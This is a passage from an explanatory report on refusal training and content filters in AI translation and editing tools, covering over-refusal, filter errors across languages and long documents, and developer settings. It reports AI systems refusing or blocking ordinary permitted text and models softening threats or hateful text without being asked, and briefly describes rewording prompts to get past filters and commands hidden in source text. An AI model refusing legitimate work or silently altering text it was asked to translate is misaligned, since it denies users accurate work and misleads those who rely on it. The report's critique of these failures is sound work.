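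With the instruction, GPT-3.5 Turbo went from no successes among 94 texts to about 68. Suppose that each success was a refusal, and that without the instruction the model refused one harmless text in 1,000. If the instruction changed only the model's tendency to refuse, a rough calculation suggests that the model would then refuse about half of all harmless texts, making it useless as a translation tool. So the instruction either made the model better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones or caused a very large number of wrongful refusals.

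There is good reason to expect some real improvement from telling the model to check whether a text is harmful. A model can translate a text without considering whether it is harmful, so the instruction could give it information that it would not otherwise have used. A reminder adds little to a direct request, because the model already has to process the harmful part to identify the request. The step-by-step answers may also have helped, since Gupta and Tanwisuth turned off or limited extended reasoning in several of their models.

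The two findings are therefore compatible, and the disagreement is mainly about what a developer should expect. A test could settle it by translating the 94 hateful texts and harmless texts on the same subjects, such as news reports and history lessons, with and without the safety check. Until then, a developer who adds a check should measure refusals of legitimate text as well as harmful translations.

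### Training on harmful documents

How instructions affect a model depends on what it has already learned, which training can change. In the most direct attempt at this, described earlier, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained two early Llama models to refuse harmful documents.

The researchers collected 2,000 harmful documents averaging about 700 tokens and used Llama 2, with a strong safety instruction, to write a refusal suited to each one. They then trained the models to maximise a sum with two parts:

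Σ log *p*(helpful answer | harmless request) + Σ log *p*(refusal | task, harmful document)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to the desired response. The first part covered 20,000 harmless requests and kept the model from learning to always refuse. The second part covered between 10 and 2,000 harmful documents. With 500 of these, refusals made up about 2.4% of the examples.

Training on more refusals did not reliably help. After 2,000 examples of refusing to translate, Llama 2 processed 64% of harmful documents on other tasks, up from 54% after 500. Training on refusals across several tasks sometimes worked better. After 500 examples of refusing to change the capitalisation of harmful documents, Llama 2 still changed it in 75% of them, but this fell to 30% when the examples were spread over five tasks.

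With this mixture, Llama 2 still summarised 96% of ordinary news articles, but the first Llama model summarised only 29%, compared with 82% when all 500 examples had concerned summarising. Llama 2 had become better at telling harmful documents from ordinary ones, while much of the first model's change was a greater tendency to refuse any document.

No one appears to have published a direct successor that uses newer models. The closest later work is OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which trains a model to judge the safety of its output instead of deciding from the request whether to refuse. The model learns to be as helpful as possible without breaking content rules. OpenAI reports that this made responses safer when a request could have a harmless or harmful purpose, and about as safe as before when the request was openly malicious.

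Judging the output should in principle close part of the gap, because a translated pamphlet is harmful text even if the request was routine. But if the rules make an exception for text the user supplied, the model should learn to translate the pamphlet. Without that exception, it may learn to refuse or to produce a milder version that stays within the rules. Toning down the text works well when answering a dangerous question, but it makes a translation inaccurate, so a tool that does this should at least mark what it has changed.

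Chu and colleagues propose adding professional ethics to safety training, though they did not test the idea. For instance, a model asked for a translation could first look up the code of conduct for human translators and then follow it.

In *Translate, then Detect*, by contrast, training Llama 3.1 8B to translate made it refuse fewer toxic posts. Using the retrained model's translations, an English classifier became better at finding toxic posts in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of text online. In some languages with little text online, the classifier did worse, even though it received more of the posts.

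## What content filters catch, miss and wrongly block

A content filter can stop text that the model itself would have translated, rewritten or edited. Because the filter is a separate classifier, a company can add one to a dedicated translation system that never refuses, or change its settings without retraining the model. But a filter usually classifies text without information about who wants it or why. If a recruiter and a content moderator both submit the same extremist pamphlet for translation, such a filter will treat the two requests alike, although it should block only the recruiter's.

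Filters commonly score how likely a text is to be harmful. The filter described in IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* splits text into sentences and scores each one. Setting a lower threshold for blocking stops more harmful text, but also more harmless text.

### Reading the input, the output or both

An input filter checks a request before the model responds, so its decision cannot depend on the output. Suppose a researcher asks for a neutral one-sentence description of an extremist pamphlet. The model might write, "This pamphlet praises an attack on civilians and urges readers to join another", which would be useless to a recruiter. An input filter would probably still block the request, while an output filter would probably allow the description but block a full translation.

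A filter that checks only the model's output cannot distinguish a faithful translation of propaganda from propaganda the model wrote from scratch. It therefore cannot apply a rule like OpenAI's transformation exception, which depends on whether the user supplied the text.

Many products filter both input and output. Apple's guardrails do, according to *SystemLanguageModel*, a page of Apple's developer documentation. Developers may not know which filter caused a block, but one described a way to find out in an October 2026 post in *Foundation Models*. The developer had asked Apple's cloud model for basic facts about sunken warships, such as their names and depths, and Apple's software refused. The developer then sent the same texts with a request to reply only "OK". If the model answered, the text had passed the input filter, so the output filter must have caused the original refusal.

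Of the 11 refusals in the post, six came from the output filter and five from the input filter. One of the ships was a destroyer that is now an artificial reef. Apple's model did not refuse a request about a ship that sank in a cyclone, which suggests that the wartime history set off the filters.

Output filters can also be unpredictable, because a model may word its answer differently each time. Another developer in the same forum used Apple's cloud model to explain what songs are about. It refused to explain "Question" by the Moody Blues, then accepted an identical request 52 seconds later. Its explanation of Elvis Presley's "In the Ghetto" was cut off after 169 characters, as it described snow on a Chicago morning.

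A filter can weaken a warning by cutting off the output partway through. When a developer displays text as the model produces it, the filter on Microsoft's Azure service lets each part through until it finds one to block, and Microsoft cautions that the result might be incomplete. If the filter stopped the output between the two sentences of the medicine leaflet, a patient would see the limit of four tablets but not the instruction to stop and call a doctor. A translation tool should withdraw the unfinished text or show clearly where it breaks off.

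Blocking a text when either of two filters flags it increases both correct and incorrect blocks. In a hypothetical example, each filter catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the two filters together catch 99% of harmful texts and wrongly block 9.75% of harmless ones.

| When the tool blocks | Harmful texts blocked | Harmless texts blocked |
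|---|---|---|
| One filter flags the text | 90% | 5% |
| Either of two filters flags it | 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99% | 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 9.8% |
| Both filters flag it | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% |

In translation, the two filters read versions of the same text, so their errors will often coincide and the real differences should be smaller.

Companies also have to decide what happens when the filter breaks down. Azure lets the request through unfiltered, with an error message that the developer's software can detect. Apple seems to block the request instead. In an error log that a developer posted on Apple's forum during a 2025 trial period, a request failed as a safety violation because the software could not find the safety model. Azure's approach is better for a nurse who needs a leaflet immediately, while Apple's is safer in a public app that anyone can use to translate propaganda.

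### When a tool's own instructions set off the filter

An input filter that scans a product's hidden instructions can block the product itself, as happened with the Drupal translation module described earlier. The bug report proposes deleting the instruction that set off Azure's filter. That would restore translation but remove a protection against commands hidden in the source text.

The cause was probably a filter for what Microsoft calls prompt attacks, which are attempts to make a model break its rules. Microsoft's examples include requests for encoded output. Encoding is also an ordinary transformation task, which OpenAI's exception expressly permitted, so a web developer who asks for a sentence in URL encoding could trigger the same filter.

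### Why strength in each language matters

Microsoft trained and tested its filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It says the service can work in many other languages but that quality might vary. The list leaves out Arabic, and also Vietnamese, Somali and Armenian, three languages in which medical translation has proved unreliable. Some commercial filters support only English.

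The direction of translation also matters. If the pamphlet is translated from Arabic into French, Azure's output filter works in a language that Microsoft tested, but its input filter does not. Translating from French into Arabic reverses this, and translating from Arabic into Somali means both filters work in untested languages. A company that filters only the input or only the output to save money could therefore have good protection in one direction and poor protection in the other.

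A filter can perform badly in a language by missing harmful text, such as a local euphemism for killing, or by flagging harmless text, such as an ordinary word it misclassifies as a slur. These errors require opposite fixes, so a developer who finds that a filter is weak in Somali needs to know which kind it makes before changing the threshold.

Filters can miss harmful output even in languages they have been tested on. In the main experiment by Chu and colleagues, OpenAI's Moderation model appeared to miss many hateful translations into Chinese. A product can instead translate everything into English and filter the English version. In Meta's *Translate, then Detect* experiment, this improved detection in most of the languages but made it worse in some of the others. An English filter also cannot flag a threat that the translation has removed.

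Apple staff told developers in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* that locale, the combination of language and region, influences the company's guardrails, and asked them to include it when reporting wrongful blocks. An app tested in American English may therefore behave differently in Mexican Spanish.

### Harmful passages inside longer documents

Filters that work well on a short text can fail on a long one. Chu and colleagues tested four filters on 94 hateful texts that nine models were asked to translate. Three of the filters were versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and the fourth was OpenAI's Moderation. All four screened only the input. The researchers gave the filters each hateful text alone, then within a longer, otherwise harmless document, and finally had them screen the longer document in segments. People judged whether the translations were harmful. The table gives the harmful response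 rates for GPT-5.2.

| Filter | Short text | Longer document | Longer document in segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.053 | 0.894 | 0.340 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.000 | 0.957 | 0.170 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.000 | 0.755 | 0.032 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.000 | 0.053 | 0.011 |

With Llama Guard 3 as the filter, GPT-5.2 produced no harmful translations of the short texts but did produce them for about 71 of the longer documents. That number fell to three when the filter checked the documents in segments. Screening in segments helped with every filter, but the original Llama Guard still let through about a third of the harmful material.

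These rates combine the errors of the filter and the model, because a harmful translation appears only if the filter passes the text and the model then translates it. They still give a minimum for how much each filter missed. With Llama Guard 2 as the filter, Qwen3 produced harmful translations of 97.9% of the longer documents, so the filter must have missed at least 92 of the 94. Gemma's rate with the same filter was only 9.6%, although the filter had screened the same documents and missed just as many. A weak filter therefore matters most when the model seldom refuses.

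OpenAI's filter had an advantage in this test because Chu and colleagues had used it to choose the harmful texts. It was therefore bound to flag them when they were presented alone. Its result on longer documents is more impressive because the selection method didn't guarantee it, though the harmful texts were still ones this filter could easily detect.

Like the safety-check experiment, this one did not measure over-blocking, since every document contained something harmful. This matters especially for screening in segments, because each segment is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments and each error is independent:

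- A document of 20 segments has a 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% chance of a wrongful block.
- A book of 300 segments has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance.

Splitting a text into segments also removes context. A historian might quote a paragraph of wartime propaganda and spend the next page critiquing it. If the quotation falls in its own segment, the filter checks the propaganda without the critique. IBM's approach of judging one sentence at a time removes even more context. A tool could reduce this problem by using segments only to find suspicious passages, then judging each passage with the surrounding text. It could also withhold one passage, visibly mark the omission, and translate the rest of the book.

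### What developers can adjust

Apple offers developers a setting for transformation tasks. The Python version of Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* describes it as allowing "greater flexibility in content transformation tasks while maintaining basic safety measures". Apple staff recommended it to developers whose apps summarised news, but described it as a way to turn the guardrails off.

*Safety and Best Practices*, an independent guide for app developers, explains that under the looser setting, sensitive material in the input no longer causes an error by itself, but the model may still decline. When it does, it returns an ordinary sentence such as "I cannot help with that request", which the app could easily mistake for the translation.

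The looser setting applies only to plain text, not to structured output, in which the model fills in fixed fields so that an app can put each piece of information in the right place. This limit appears in Apple's documentation, and tests described in the guide confirmed it. A translation app that asked for a translated leaflet and its warnings in separate fields, so that it could print the warnings in red, would return to the stricter filter.

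*False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data* describes this limit in a snooker app, where the surname of the player Judd Trump apparently set off the filter. The looser setting let the model describe him in plain text, but the filter still blocked it from producing his name, nationality and date of birth as separate items, which the app needed to display on a card. The information came from the developer's own checked database.

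Azure rates text as safe, low, medium or high severity in each of its four categories and lets developers choose the severity at which blocking starts. They can set different thresholds for input and output, but need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off or have it label text without blocking. The table compares these designs with two others, from Microsoft's *Content Safety Moderation with Windows Copilot Runtime* and AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

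| Filter | What a developer can change |
|---|---|
| Apple, model on the device | A looser setting for transformation tasks, for plain text only |
| Apple, cloud model | No guardrail setting, according to developers |
| Microsoft, Azure | The severity that triggers a block; approval needed to stop blocking altogether |
| Microsoft, models on Windows devices | The sensitivity for input and for output |
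| Amazon Bedrock | Whether to block harmful content or only report it |

Amazon's report-only mode lets a developer measure how often a filter would block real users before turning on blocking. A translation service could run a filter in this mode for a month, have people read a sample of the flagged texts, and then choose a threshold. This is more useful than testing on harmful texts alone because it shows how many ordinary letters, news articles and leaflets the filter would stop.

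A filter's behaviour may also change after an app goes on sale. In *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?*, a developer reported that requests that had worked a few weeks earlier began to fail around the release of iOS 26.5. Apple lists new versions of its model for iOS 26.4 and 27.0 but not for 26.5, so a change to the filter is a plausible cause. A clinic that relies on such a tool would have to repeat its tests after every update.

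### Moderators, historians, courts and asylum seekers

Azure's thresholds work well only if Azure rates harmful texts higher than legitimate ones. Microsoft's published definitions suggest that it often would not. The table applies these definitions to texts that someone might need translated. Microsoft directly names the first, third, fourth and fifth kinds of text, and the other matches are interpretations.

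| Text | Category | Likely severity |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper that quotes a slur | Hate | Low |
| Asylum seeker's account of a beating | Violence | Low, or medium if graphic |
| Neutral reference to the Holocaust | Violence | Medium |
| News report that names a terrorist group without praising it | Violence | Medium |
| Text that denies the Holocaust | Hate | Medium |
| Detailed account of rape in a court statement | Sexual | High |
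| The extremist pamphlet | Violence | High |

A developer who blocks everything rated medium or above could stop a historian's neutral account of the Holocaust along with a text that denies it happened. Raising the violence threshold to high would let the historian's account through. But Microsoft also rates some instructions for violent attacks as medium, so no threshold can block those instructions and still allow the account.

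The definitions also overlap. Microsoft rates violence-related terms as safe in contexts such as history and education, which could cover the historian's account as well. It is hard to predict which definition the filter would apply, so a museum or university would need to test its own documents.

People who have suffered the worst violence may have the most trouble getting their words translated. An asylum seeker's detailed account of sexual violence could receive the highest severity rating even though she is the victim, and a filter set to any ordinary threshold would block it. If the tool left out only the flagged passage, her statement might seem to lack details that the asylum decision depends on, which could be worse than an obvious failure to translate it.

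A moderation team or court service could ask Microsoft to approve a setting that labels text without blocking it. Moderators could then use the labels to review the most serious posts first. Someone translating her own statement on a phone cannot apply for this setting, and may not know which company's filter blocked it.

Most of the direct evidence of over-blocking comes from app developers' complaints. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, one developer reported that mainstream political news was blocked. Another, building a camping assistant, said that more than half of prompts failed, including questions about purifying water and where to put a tent. In one trial version of Apple's system, the filter blocked questions about the capitals of real countries, including France, but allowed the same question about Gondor, a kingdom in *The Lord of the Rings*. Apple had fixed this by the next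 trial version.

These reports show that filters wrongly block ordinary text, but they are a poor guide to how often, because people complain when something fails and many of the reports concern unfinished software. Loosening the filter does not always solve the problem. Apple's looser setting made no difference to the health app on the trial version of iOS 27 because the model itself was refusing.

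*Safety and Best Practices* gives a rare before-and-after figure for over-blocking. In an app where people wrote about trauma and grief, only about 60% of appropriate prompts got a response at first. Using Apple's looser setting and showing the model examples of compassionate answers raised this to nearly 100%. These figures come from one developer, who could not name the app and gave no matching figure for harmful prompts. They still suggest that developers can greatly reduce over-blocking when they measure it.

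### Threats and insults that come out milder

A filter can affect a translation without blocking it, because developers and users may change the text to avoid the filter. In *"FoundationModels GenerationError error 2" on iOS 26 beta 3*, Apple staff advised a developer whose prompt was blocked to consider removing potentially sensitive words. *Safety and Best Practices* gives an example of software that does this automatically. When the filter blocks a user's text, the software replaces strong words with milder ones and tries again.

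That may be acceptable in an app that answers questions about religion, where the user still gets a relevant reply. In a translation tool, it would falsify the source text before the model received it. Suppose a woman translates a message from her former partner. All three versions here are invented.

| Version | What she reads |
|---|---|
| Faithful | "Talk to the police again and you're dead." |
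| Softened | "Please don't contact the police again, or there will be problems." |
| Withheld, with a notice | "This message contains a threat of violence. Show the full translation?" |

The softened version removes a warning she needs. She might ignore the message or tell no one about it. A police officer who relied on that version might mistake a death threat for a quarrel. The version with a notice protects her better if she can open the full translation and it is accurate.

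Masking profanity is a milder form of the same problem. A translation service can replace swear words with asterisks, which at least show that something is missing, or delete them and leave a clean sentence. Masking "damn" loses little, but a slur may be the only sign that an attacker chose his victim for her religion, and someone investigating a hate crime needs to know which word he used. Microsoft says it aims to keep profanity in translation, which serves that investigator better than masking does, though filtering it might be reasonable in a children's app.

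Models can also soften text without being told to, as some did when they offered Chu and colleagues a politer version of a hateful text. An output filter would probably let a mild enough version through.

Hidden instructions meant to make a tool safer can also weaken warnings. *Safety and Best Practices* gives a sample prompt for a positive, family-friendly summary that keeps an optimistic tone and includes only the highlights. This is a sensible precaution in an entertainment app, but the same prompt could remove the sentence about yellow skin from the medicine leaflet.

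A product that filters both input and output could compare the two ratings to detect softening. If the source message rates high for violence and the translation rates low, the tool has probably removed a threat, and the product could alert the reader. The comparison would also detect harm that the tool added. It would work best between languages in which the filter is equally strong, because otherwise a difference in ratings might reflect the filter's weakness in one of them.

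### When the filter stops help from arriving

The app one sec helps people spend less time on social media, partly by asking them to talk through why they want to open it. Many of its users struggle with their mental health, so its developers use Apple's model to detect whether a user seems to be in deep distress. If so, the app shows a banner with crisis resources. But according to *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, the content filter often triggers before the app receives the model's answer, so some of the people the banner was meant for never see it.

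The app could show the banner after every block, but Apple's filters also block content about politics and shipwrecks, and the error doesn't give a specific reason. The developers have asked Apple for more specific errors. Azure's labels include a category and a severity, so an app built on them could respond to self-harm differently from violence.

Azure can also block a request for help. Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm text is a message from someone who is having thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. The strictest setting would block it. Microsoft gives its highest self-harm rating to instructions for writing a goodbye message to family, so a filter could stop a tool from helping with a suicide note like Sophie Rottenberg's. However, the software would receive only an error, and the developer would have to build the supportive reply.

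### Blocking, passing, warning and offering help

A developer's best response to flagged text depends on who is in danger. Withholding the result may protect other people, as with the pamphlet, but when the user or reader is at risk, it may hide the danger from the person who most needs to know about it.

| Response | Where it works well | Where it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Instructions for an attack, in a public tool | Evidence, history, a victim's own statement |
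| Pass | Courts and moderators with trained staff | Propaganda that a recruiter wants polished |
| Pass with a notice | Threats, or a pamphlet that an aid worker cannot read | Cases where the notice is vague or appears too often |
| Withhold suggestions and offer help | A suicide note in an editing tool | A counsellor or relative who needs the note translated |

Blocking is the easiest response to build, and Azure returns an error by default. The user needs to know that something was blocked. WWDC Notes' *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models*, a summary of Apple's talk, advises developers to show an error when the user asked for the result, but says they can ignore errors in features that run on their own. That works for an optional summary, but if a browser automatically translates a web page and leaves out a paragraph, it should show the reader where text is missing.

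Apple's Writing Tools show a notice for some text but let users continue. In *writing tools are basically useless*, a forum thread from January 2026, the user woolypants complained of getting the notice about 90% of the time, once when trying to shorten a social media post, and took it for a refusal. Another user replied that it was only a warning and that clicking "Continue" would still produce the rewrite.

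The notice also gives no reason. In *What about my school paper is Writing Tools not designed to work*, a student who wanted a grammar check was told that the tools were not designed for this type of content. The student tested the paper one paragraph at a time and traced the problem to a passage about a past relationship. Changing "affair" to "romance" did not help. The passage was not explicit, but the student was rewriting a personal story to satisfy a filter. People who see the notice on harmless essays also learn to click past it when the warning matters.

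A more useful notice would state the problem and how the tool handled it: "This text appears to encourage violence. The translation keeps its original wording." An aid worker would then know what she had found before she forwarded it, and a moderator could keep working. The notice would not stop a recruiter, so a public tool might still block the pamphlet's instructions for joining the next attack and translate the rest, leaving a visible gap. This requires a filter that can mark individual passages, so segment-level errors matter again.

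An editing tool given a suicide note could leave the wording unchanged, ask how the writer is and show a crisis line for the writer's country. It should not delete the note, because that could feel like punishment and would remove something a friend or doctor might need to see. A translation tool has less reason to withhold its result, because the user may be a mother who has found a note in her daughter's room and immediately needs an accurate translation and advice on whom to call.
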